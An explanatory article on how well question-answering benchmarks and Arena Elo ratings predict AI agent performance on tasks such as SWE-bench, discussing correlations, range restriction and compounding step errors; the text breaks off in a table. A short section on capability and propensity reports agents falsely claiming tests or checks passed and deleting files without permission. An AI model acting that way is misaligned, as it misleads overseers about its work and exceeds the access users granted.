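# Question-answering benchmarks and Elo ratings as predictors of AI agent behaviour

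## What do question-answering benchmarks, Elo ratings and agent tests measure?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. People use language models to answer messages in a chat or to act as *agents*. An agent repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page, and uses the result to decide what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Many of the scores people use to compare models are based on single answers. Question-answering benchmarks give the share of exam questions a model gets right, while Elo ratings, on a scale borrowed from chess, summarise people's votes between two models' answers. Buyers and researchers use both to predict how a model will perform as an agent, but they disagree about how accurate those predictions are.

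Suppose a company in the autumn of 2026 wants an agent to fix bugs in its software. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as answering 95.3% of a set of hard science questions correctly, one percentage point behind the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Arena, a website where visitors vote between models' answers, rates the same Gemini model at 1493 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506. With that gap, Claude should win about 52 of every 100 votes between them that pick a winner. Arena also lists prices of $3 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for Gemini and $40 for Claude. Gemini may be a bargain, but neither its score nor its rating comes from a test of fixing bugs.

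Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that test results serve two audiences. Model developers want to know which changes to training or design improve accuracy, while programmers who build products want to know which system to use and how much it costs. In a case study of NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, they found that a test that suits the developers can mislead the programmers.

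### From input to score

GPQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. The commonly used version, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. One item, printed in Inspect Evals' public implementation, *GPQA*, describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy spread of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, the spread is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger. The model may reason in writing before it gives a single letter as its answer. A program compares each answer with the key, and the score is the percentage that match. Blind guessing gives 25%. Artificial Analysis reports that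 experts with doctorates in the field reach 65% and skilled non-experts with web access reach 34%. The one-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra amounts to two questions.

Arena relies on visitors' votes rather than an answer key. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and then picks the better one, declares a tie or chooses "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can keep chatting before they vote, but few do so for long. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that conversations in the site's first months averaged 1.3 turns, with prompts averaging 95 tokens and answers 269. A statistical model of paired comparisons converts the votes into ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings gives the share of wins expected for each.

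Such a rating only places a model relative to its rivals, so a score of 1500 does not mean that its answers reach any set level of quality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

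*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds tasks for agents from bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each one, it takes a repair that the project had already accepted and restores the code to its state before that repair. One task, reproduced in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. The report, a few lines long, describes how a function named kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable that has no value yet. The agent receives the report and the whole codebase, and has to fix the bug. Across SWE-bench, the codebase averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, and the human repair changes an average of 33 lines.

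Runs differ, but in a plausible one the agent searches the code for kernS, opens the file, runs the example and reproduces the crash. It edits the function and runs the example again. It may get a different error and edit again, before trying the project's existing tests and stopping when it judges the task finished. The hidden tests run after it stops. Some of them failed before the human repair and passed after it. For this task, the test of this kind checks that kernS turns that text into the expression 2x/(x−1). Others passed both before and after the repair, and catch damage elsewhere in the code. The task counts as solved only if all the hidden tests pass, regardless of how many steps the agent took.

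SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released with the benchmark's makers, after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 tasks for vague issue reports and unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed, and showed that leading models could recite some of the human-written fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the test, but much of the research comparing question scores with agent scores still relies on it.

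| | GPQA question | Arena vote | SWE-bench Verified task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | One answer | Usually one answer | As many actions as the agent takes, up to a limit |
| Feedback along the way | None | The visitor's next message, if there is one | The output of every command |
| Tools | None | None in a plain text chat | Typically a command line and a way to edit files |
| Judge | An answer key | One visitor | Hidden tests |
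| Success | The right letter | A preference over one other answer | Edited code that passes every test |

Agent tests also cost more to run than question-answering benchmarks. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimated that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a GPQA question costs just under a cent and a SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19, about 130 times as much. Questions need only access to the model, while agent tasks also need a prepared computing environment. These differences largely explain why people turn to question scores first.

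### Static benchmarks, arena ratings and agent benchmarks

GPQA is a *static benchmark*, which means the model answers a fixed set of questions once each, without tools or feedback, and its answers are marked against a key. MMLU is an older, easier static benchmark of four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. An *arena rating* is an Elo-scale rating computed from people's votes between two models' answers to the same prompt. An *agent benchmark* is a set of tasks in a working environment, and the score depends on the end state the agent reaches.

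SWE-bench Verified and GAIA are both agent benchmarks. GAIA has an answer key, like GPQA, but it tests agents because finding its short factual answers usually takes web searches, several files and some calculation. In tau-bench, the agent plays a customer-service clerk who talks to a simulated customer, has to follow a written policy, and changes records in a database. The score depends largely on the final state of the database. 𝜏³-Banking, a successor that Artificial Analysis runs, sets the same kind of task in a bank with a large and disorderly store of help documents.

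To act as an agent, a model needs a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the harness for its office-work test, AA-Briefcase. The model gets a sealed Linux computer without internet access, a tool for running commands on it, up to 500 turns, and separate tools for handing in the finished files and for giving up. The same task can be run with or without a loop. In their first SWE-bench experiments, Jimenez and colleagues pasted files from the codebase into the prompt and had each model write its repair in one go; Claude 2, the best at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

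Chatbots and agents are also less distinct than these definitions suggest. Kapoor and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree. In their view, a system is more of an agent the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model, rather than a fixed program, controls what happens next.

Test publishers have been moving towards agent tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the best models now score so close to the maximum that the test barely separates them. Artificial Analysis's current index includes neither GPQA nor MMLU, and most of its nine tests give an agent a task to carry out. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena opened a separate ranking for agents in June 2026 that uses signs such as retries and users' disapproval as well as votes.

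### Capability and propensity

*Capability* is what a model can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has a choice. An agent may be able to run a project's tests but skip them and report that they all passed. It still gets full marks on SWE-bench Verified if its fix happens to work.

Cases like this occur in real use. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own work. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. GPQA can't test whether a model would delete files without permission, because the model only answers questions. A voter in a text chat might notice a false claim in an answer but doesn't see any actions.

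Some agent benchmarks combine capability and propensity in one score. In AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of office workflows, an agent earns credit for each objective it completes but gets zero for the whole task if it breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that was true at the start and must stay true. An agent can therefore score low because it could not do the work or because it broke a guardrail while doing it. Forecasts of capability may be good even when forecasts of propensity are poor, so each needs separate evidence.

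### How to measure a forecast

The *predictive validity* of a score is how well it predicts a result that was not used to calculate the score. If GPQA scores have high predictive validity for SWE-bench Verified, someone who knows only a new model's GPQA score can estimate how many of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified the model will fix.

Researchers usually begin with a correlation across models that have taken both tests. Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With *x* for one score, *y* for the other and a bar for the average,

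$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1. The *rank correlation*, Spearman's rho, applies the same formula to the models' places in each table and ignores the distances between them. If no two models tie, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two places. Take five invented models:

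| Model | Question test | Place | Agent test | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 62% | 2 |
| B | 93% | 2 | 70% | 1 |
| C | 90% | 3 | 45% | 4 |
| D | 80% | 4 | 50% | 3 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 20% | 5 |

Four models shift by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Pearson's *r* is higher, at 0.91, because it reflects the size of the gaps between scores, and E trails far behind on both tests. Most researchers would call either figure strong, and eight of the ten pairs of models come out in the right order. But a buyer who picks the top model on the question test gets A, whose success rate on the agent tasks is eight percentage points below B's. The correlation can be strong despite this error because it covers all five models, and a buyer usually cares about only the two or three near the top.

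### A weak claim and a strong one

The weaker criticism of question-answering scores and arena ratings is that they miss some of what matters in an agent, and the stronger is that they provide almost no information about agents.

The weak form is plausible because question-answering benchmarks test fewer abilities than agent tests do. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) write in *APTBench* that static tests cannot directly measure the "planning-action-feedback" loop, in which an agent changes course in response to what it has just seen. Song and colleagues sorted tests by which of eleven abilities they require. GPQA and MMLU require two, following instructions and reasoning, while SWE-bench Verified requires nine, including planning, using tools and recovering from errors. GPQA and MMLU therefore probably miss some of what SWE-bench Verified measures.

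The scores may still be useful, because abilities may rise and fall together from model to model, in which case a test of two of them gives a fair idea of the rest. Agent work also involves reasoning, and Epoch AI defends reasoning tests by arguing that an agent may fail because it cannot think through a problem it meets during a task. Qin and colleagues come closer to saying the scores are useless when they conclude that general benchmarks fail to reflect how models perform as agents. Their most striking example is six models that score between 86 and 88 on MMLU but span 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. MMLU is therefore little help in choosing among those six. The example is weak evidence that MMLU is useless in general, since the six had nearly equal MMLU scores, and it doesn't show what a gap of 20 points on MMLU would mean.

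If the strong form is right, question scores and agent scores should be almost uncorrelated, even across models of very different strength, and a new model's question scores should barely help predict its agent score. The weak form can be true even if the correlation is high. It requires only that some prediction errors are large enough to change a decision, such as by putting A and B in the wrong order, or that the questions never reveal some kind of conduct, such as deleting a user's files.

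## How closely do question-answering scores track agent scores?

Published correlations between question-answering scores and agent scores range from −0.65 to above 0.95. They vary this much partly because researchers compare different models and use different questions, and partly because many researchers have data on only about ten models.

### Weak correlations among similar models

The six models with nearly equal MMLU scores and a 30-point spread on SWE-bench Verified come from a larger comparison. Qin and colleagues collected published scores for twelve models, most of them from 2025, on five static benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and short programming exercises. They compared these with scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and the shop and airline versions of tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench. Most of the Pearson correlations between the static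 and agent benchmarks were negative. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, GLM-4.5 scored below 80 while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92, but all three had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores.

A negative correlation here is better explained by the narrow range of question-answering scores than by more knowledgeable models being worse agents. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their SWE-bench Verified scores ran from around 20 to over 60. When the scores on one test are that close together, one or two unusual models can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. The p-values for SWE-bench Verified were also high, which means that unrelated scores would often produce correlations of that size by chance.

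Qin and colleagues also tested different versions of each model on the questions and the agent tasks. *Base models* answered the questions, and the post-trained versions did the agent tasks. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet had post-training, the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. They chose this design because they wanted to help developers judge a model before paying for post-training, and because base models can hardly work as agents. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved none of the tasks. But under this design, whatever a developer did in post-training can weaken the correlation. The figures also don't measure how closely a finished model's question score tracks its own agent score, which is the comparison a buyer makes.

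Yu and colleagues also examined how much post-training changes the order of models. They gave three base models identical further training, and the models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The developers' own released versions scored higher but ranked in the same order, at 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. This suggests that post-training does not reorder models at random, though the evidence is weak because there were only three models, each at least eight points from the next.

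Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, avoid the problem by giving both kinds of test to the same ten finished models. They chose three static benchmarks, LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR, which use single questions to test how well a model handles long texts. Agents need this ability because their instructions, commands and results can add up to more than 100,000 tokens. For the agent side they built General AgentBench, a set of 496 tasks in web search, coding, reasoning over long documents and tool use. They report weak correlations, with the lowest for coding and tool use. The only moderate one is between MRCR and the reasoning tasks, which come with no tools of their own.

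These correlations are hard to interpret because they ignore which model was ahead. They compare the size of the gap between each pair of models on the static test with the size of that pair's gap on the agent tasks. If model A beats model B by 20 points on the questions and loses by 20 points on the agent tasks, the two gaps match perfectly. An ordinary Pearson correlation between the ten models' published averages is 0.69 when each agent gets only the tools meant for its task, and 0.46 when it gets all the tools at once. Neither figure is negligible, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best long-context average of the ten and ranks sixth as an agent with all the tools.

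The main novelty of General AgentBench is that it offers models all the tools at once. Most agent benchmarks give a coding agent coding tools and a web agent a browser, but users may ask a general assistant for any kind of task. With the full set of tools, the models' average scores fell by roughly 10 to 30%, from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences between models matter more for prediction than the size of the fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by four points with the narrow tool sets (44.3 to 48.4) and by almost fifteen with the full set (30.5 to 45.0), although it had scored higher than Claude on the static long-context tests.

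Li and colleagues traced part of this loss to calls to the wrong tools. About 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool calls in tau2-bench, and about half in a web-browsing test, went to tools meant for other kinds of task. In SWE-bench the share was about 5%. Cutting the tool list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 hardly changed the model's score on the tool-use tasks, so the length of the list seems to explain little of the loss. Other models benefited from the extra tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose from 16.2% to 23.1% on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches. A static test of long-text reading offers no tools, so it can't measure whether a model would misuse extra tools or benefit from them.

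### Questions made from agents' work

However, Qin and colleagues also found that base models' scores on APTBench, a test they built, had a strong positive correlation with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. APTBench is a static benchmark, like MMLU, but its almost 6,000 questions are made largely from records of successful work on software and web research. In a typical question, the model reads a bug report and every step an agent has taken so far, and chooses what the agent should do next. In one example, the right answer is to rerun the script that reproduces the bug, to see whether the fix worked. The wrong answers are sensible plans from later in the same record, such as checking whether the change affects other tests.

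That contrast was not quite fair, because several models in the MMLU comparison, including Qwen3-235B, had no public base model to test on APTBench. Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using ten pairs of base and post-trained models, including Nemotron models from Nvidia, their own company. All the correlations below are with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Questions for the base model | Pearson's *r* | Spearman's rho |
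|---|---|---|
| APTBench, web research | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| APTBench, software | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CRUXEval-O: predict a program's output | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RepoBench: complete code that draws on a project's other files | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench: competition problems | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval-I: work out a program's input | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| MBPP: write a short function | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval: write a short function | −0.37 | −0.39 |

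Every row in the table is a static test, and the rank correlations range from −0.39 to 0.90, so the static format alone can't explain why some question scores predict agent scores badly. The content of the questions seems to matter more. The tests near the top of the table involve choosing a next step, following what a program does, or using code from several files, all of which resemble an agent's work.

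It is harder to say what makes the APTBench questions predictive. Scores on the web-research questions predict bug-fixing scores at least as well as scores on the software questions do. Among the software questions, some of the worst predictors are about fixing bugs. Questions about where the bug is have an *r* of 0.46 and those about the agent's next command have 0.39, while questions about how to install software reach 0.91. The questions about where the bug is may be too hard. They have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the fourteen base models that Qin and colleagues tested scored between 22% and 34%. A test separates models poorly when they all score close to chance, just as it does when they all score close to 100%.

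Many of the questions are also faulty. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the software questions and judged that 43.2% have no single correct answer that matches the key. In one, two options are identical, but the key accepts only the first. Among the questions on handling installation errors, 90.5% failed the check, yet scores on that group correlate at 0.87 with SWE-bench Verified. A score can therefore predict agent results without measuring the skill it is named after. Perhaps stronger models are better at guessing which option a question-writer had in mind.

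Yu and colleagues then wrote their own multiple-choice questions and ran the project's tests to confirm that the right option fixed the bug and the wrong ones didn't. The rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.87 or 0.90, depending on the source of the questions, which is about the same as for APTBench. Better questions made the score easier to interpret, but the results from ten models show no sign that it predicted agent scores any better.

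*AgentVQA* (2026), which tests how well models understand images in agents' tasks, shows a similar pattern. It reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (exam questions with pictures) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). Scores on its spatial planning questions correlate much more strongly with one part of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.895 across 12 models.

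### Strong correlations and a general factor

The results are different with a wider range of models. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks from its database, with at least five models in common for every pair, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. According to its newsletter, the median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (The data page mentions 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another, and swaps the two medians in one passage.) A model's mathematics score is therefore almost as good a guide to its coding score as its score on another coding test.

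These categories don't separate questions from agent tasks, so 0.73 doesn't directly measure how well question scores predict agent scores. The collection does include agent results, such as the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A *time horizon* is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. If agent scores were unrelated to question scores, correlations across such a mixed collection would be unlikely to be this high.

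Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* then uses principal component analysis to examine how many separate dimensions the scores contain. The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Epoch kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used the best result where a model had been run at several reasoning settings. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch filled in each missing score with a weighted average over the five most similar models, giving the closest model the most weight.

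The analysis then looks for a weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies as much as possible from model to model. With *x*ᵢⱼ for model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, measured from that benchmark's average, the component score is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j x_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

and the procedure picks the weights *w* that give *c* the largest variance. The condition on the right stops it from inflating the variance with ever larger weights. It then searches for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Random tables of the same size also produce components, so Epoch compared the size of each one with what random data gave.

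The first component captured about half of the variance. The weights Epoch lists for it are all positive and fairly even, with GPQA Diamond highest at 0.30 and SWE-bench Verified at 0.23, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on both. This is the *general capability factor*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses dozens of benchmarks into one number, is based on the same idea.

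Half may sound like less than a correlation of 0.73 promises. For *k* benchmarks with equal spread and the same correlation *r* between every pair, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

which approaches *r* as the number of benchmarks grows. A share of a half therefore goes with typical correlations of very roughly 0.5. Epoch's two analyses cover different benchmarks and models, so they need not agree. Filling holes with the scores of similar models may also make the table look more orderly than complete results would.

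The second component was only borderline larger than would be expected by chance. Its largest positive weights are on agent tests: The Agent Company (0.42), in which agents do office work in a simulated firm; OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), in which they operate a desktop computer; and an environment built on the game Factorio (0.33). Its weights are negative on two vision tests and on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. If the component is real, two models can have the same general capability while one is the better agent and the other is better at mathematics, and a forecast from general capability would miss that difference.

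Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, many independent abilities rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, although they could spend that much even if skills transfer well. One way to tell the two worlds apart would be to give models an unusual test that nobody had trained for and see whether the first component still predicts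 their scores.

The difference matters when using question scores to forecast agent scores. In a deep world, a correlation found among last year's models should also hold for next year's, whereas in a contingent one it lasts only while developers keep improving everything at once. A company that trained hard for examinations and neglected agent work would then produce a model whose GPQA score overstated its ability as an agent. Song and colleagues lean towards optimism, because other cheap question tests already cover abilities, such as planning, that GPQA and MMLU leave out.

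Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran a similar analysis over time and argues that the general factor is weakening. Among 19 models with complete results on five question benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Psychologists typically find 40 to 60% when they analyse people's scores on different mental tests. When Krakauer grouped the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the following six months, and 64% for four later ones. Krakauer argues that the arrival of models trained to reason at length split a single ability into at least two.

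The last figure doesn't support that conclusion. With so few data points, even random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The analysis also provides little direct evidence about agents, because only 21% of its models had a score on SWE-bench Verified and none of the benchmarks in these calculations involves agent work. But the drop from 92% to 80% is consistent with a simpler effect, which also explains much of the disagreement between the weak and the strong correlations.

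### Range restriction and saturation

The correlation between two tests falls when the models being compared are similar in strength, even if the relation between the tests stays the same. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. For example, height predicts basketball skill fairly well across the whole population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Scale both tests so that each has a variance of 1 across all models. The question score then explains a part *r*² of the variance in agent scores and leaves 1 − *r*² unexplained. Now take a narrower group of models whose question scores have a standard deviation only *u* times as large. The explained part shrinks to *r*²*u*², while the unexplained part stays as it was. Dividing the explained part by the new total and taking the square root gives the correlation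 in the narrow group:

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the Pearson correlation across all models is 0.73 and a group of recent models has 0.3 times the full spread, the correlation within that group falls to 0.219/0.718, or about 0.31. This is only an illustration, because Epoch's 0.73 is a rank correlation. The table gives a few more cases.

| Spread of the narrow group (*u*) | If the full correlation is 0.73 | If it is 0.90 |
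|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Epoch makes the same point about its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer model will score higher on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

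Question scores predict agent scores with the same typical error in the narrow group as across all models, but the differences that a buyer wants to detect there are smaller than that error. If agent scores across all models have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate with MMLU at 0.73, the part that MMLU leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of 0.68 × 20, or about 14 points. Among six models with the same MMLU score, the best and worst agent scores should then differ on average by about 2.5 times that, or 35 points. The actual gap among Qin and colleagues' six models was 30 points. That is about what a fairly strong overall correlation would produce, so it does not support the claim that MMLU scores carry no information about agent performance.

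*Saturation* makes matters worse. Krakauer measures it by the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time, which approaches zero as a benchmark saturates. A saturated test can hide real differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, a model that scores 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone, which is more than the gap between the leading models. Much of that gap may be luck, which doesn't predict how well a model fixes bugs. Harder questions can solve saturation, but range restriction arises with any test when a researcher or buyer compares models of similar ability.

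Yu and colleagues explain the weak predictive performance of the short programming tests in much this way. Their ten base models scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, while the post-trained versions ranged from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. But their results show that the explanation is incomplete. Scores on RepoBench were even closer together, between 73.2% and 82.8%, yet RepoBench had the highest rank correlation of all the ordinary code tests. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged, so a range of ten points can be enough if the differences within it are real and reflect the relevant ability. RepoBench tasks require code that fits in with the rest of a project, which is much closer to a SWE-bench task than writing a short function from a description.

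The statistical explanation also fits the long-context tests poorly. The ten models' averages on those tests ranged from 31 to 69, so the scores were neither bunched nor near the ceiling, yet their correlation with General AgentBench was only 0.46 when agents had all the tools. Range restriction and saturation explain why correlations are lowest among similar models on old tests, but the tests may also measure different abilities, such as picking the right tool from a long list.

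### What ten models can establish

All of this reasoning leans on small samples. There is a standard way to see how much a correlation might owe to chance, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts *r* into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. With ten models, a 95% interval reaches 0.74 to either side of *z*, and converting the ends back gives an interval for *r*. The first four rows below use Yu and colleagues' correlations with SWE-bench Verified. The last uses the averages from Li and colleagues, with all the tools available.

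| Question test | *r* with ten models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| APTBench, software | 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| RepoBench | 0.69 | 0.11 to 0.92 |
| MBPP | 0.15 | −0.53 to 0.71 |
| HumanEval | −0.37 | −0.81 to 0.34 |
| Three long-context tests | 0.46 | −0.24 to 0.84 |

Ten models are enough to show that APTBench predicts SWE-bench Verified scores better than HumanEval does, since the two intervals are far apart. The sample is too small to rank RepoBench above MBPP with any confidence. The interval for the long-context tests includes both zero and 0.73, so the sample can't show that they are poor predictors either. As a rule of thumb, a correlation across ten models has to exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

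Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes the models are independent draws from a larger population, but three of the ten in Yu and colleagues' study are Nemotron models and two are versions of DeepSeek V4. Models from one developer share data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Yu and colleagues also warn against reading much into the difference between any two rows of their results.

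Epoch's matrix has a similar weakness where data are sparse, because it includes pairs of benchmarks with only five models in common. With five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 could be chance. The median correlation over many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair, but the pairs share models and benchmarks, so their errors tend to be correlated. A researcher would need about 45 models in each group to distinguish a true correlation of 0.73 from one of 0.31 with reasonable reliability. Few agent benchmarks have scores for that many models of similar strength, all run in the same harness.

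## Why do models with similar test scores differ on long tasks?

Qin and colleagues' six models had nearly equal MMLU scores but very different scores on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the reason may be that an agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them, so a small difference in how often two models get one step right can become a large difference in how often they finish the task.

### How small differences compound

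Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the steps before. Suppose also that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then gets the first two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, the first three with probability *p*³, and the whole task with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Over 100 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of its tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%. Setting *p*ⁿ to one half and solving for *n* gives the length of task that an agent completes half the time:

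$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

The approximation works when *p* is close to 1. In that range, the length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long.

| Steps right | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
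| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost never | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

A 30-point gap on SWE-bench Verified could come from a difference of about one percentage point in how often models get each step right. If every task took 50 steps and one wrong step meant failure, a model would need to get 97.9% of steps right to solve 35% of the tasks, and 99.1% to solve 65%.

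Static benchmarks are too short to detect differences of this size. If a test had 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, but each was as easy as one step of an agent's work, a model with a true accuracy of 99% would miss two questions on average, and a model with 99.9% would usually miss none. The gap of 0.9 percentage points is only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference between their scores (0.74 points). About one time in five, the weaker model would score at least as high as the stronger one. The test would need roughly 1,050 questions to detect the gap four times in five at the usual 5% significance level.

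But compounding can only widen the gap between two models, not change their order. If model A is more accurate than model B at every step, its chance of getting all *n* steps right, *p*ⁿ, is higher at every task length. The formula can't explain a case like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best long-context average among Li and colleagues' ten models but came sixth as an agent with all the tools. A reversal like this must have another cause. For example, the questions may test the wrong skills, or one model's accuracy may fall faster than another's as a task goes on.

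### A long task with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests make AI progress look slower than it is. When a model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, its test score rises by only 0.5 and then 0.25 percentage points, but the length of task it can complete doubles each time.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how long models can sustain a task that needs almost no thought. The prompt includes a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The dictionary provides all the knowledge and the list of words provides the plan, so the model only has to carry it out. They call this *execution*, and suspect that researchers often mistake failures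 of execution for failures of reasoning.

Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), received one word per turn and answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Among the models that were nearly perfect on a single step, the larger ones lasted longer, though a one-step test would have rated them all about equal.

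Leading models of 2025 did far better when they could reason before answering. The test measured the largest number of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below gives the constant accuracy per step, *p*, that would produce each result if accuracy over *n* steps were *p*ⁿ.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
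|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
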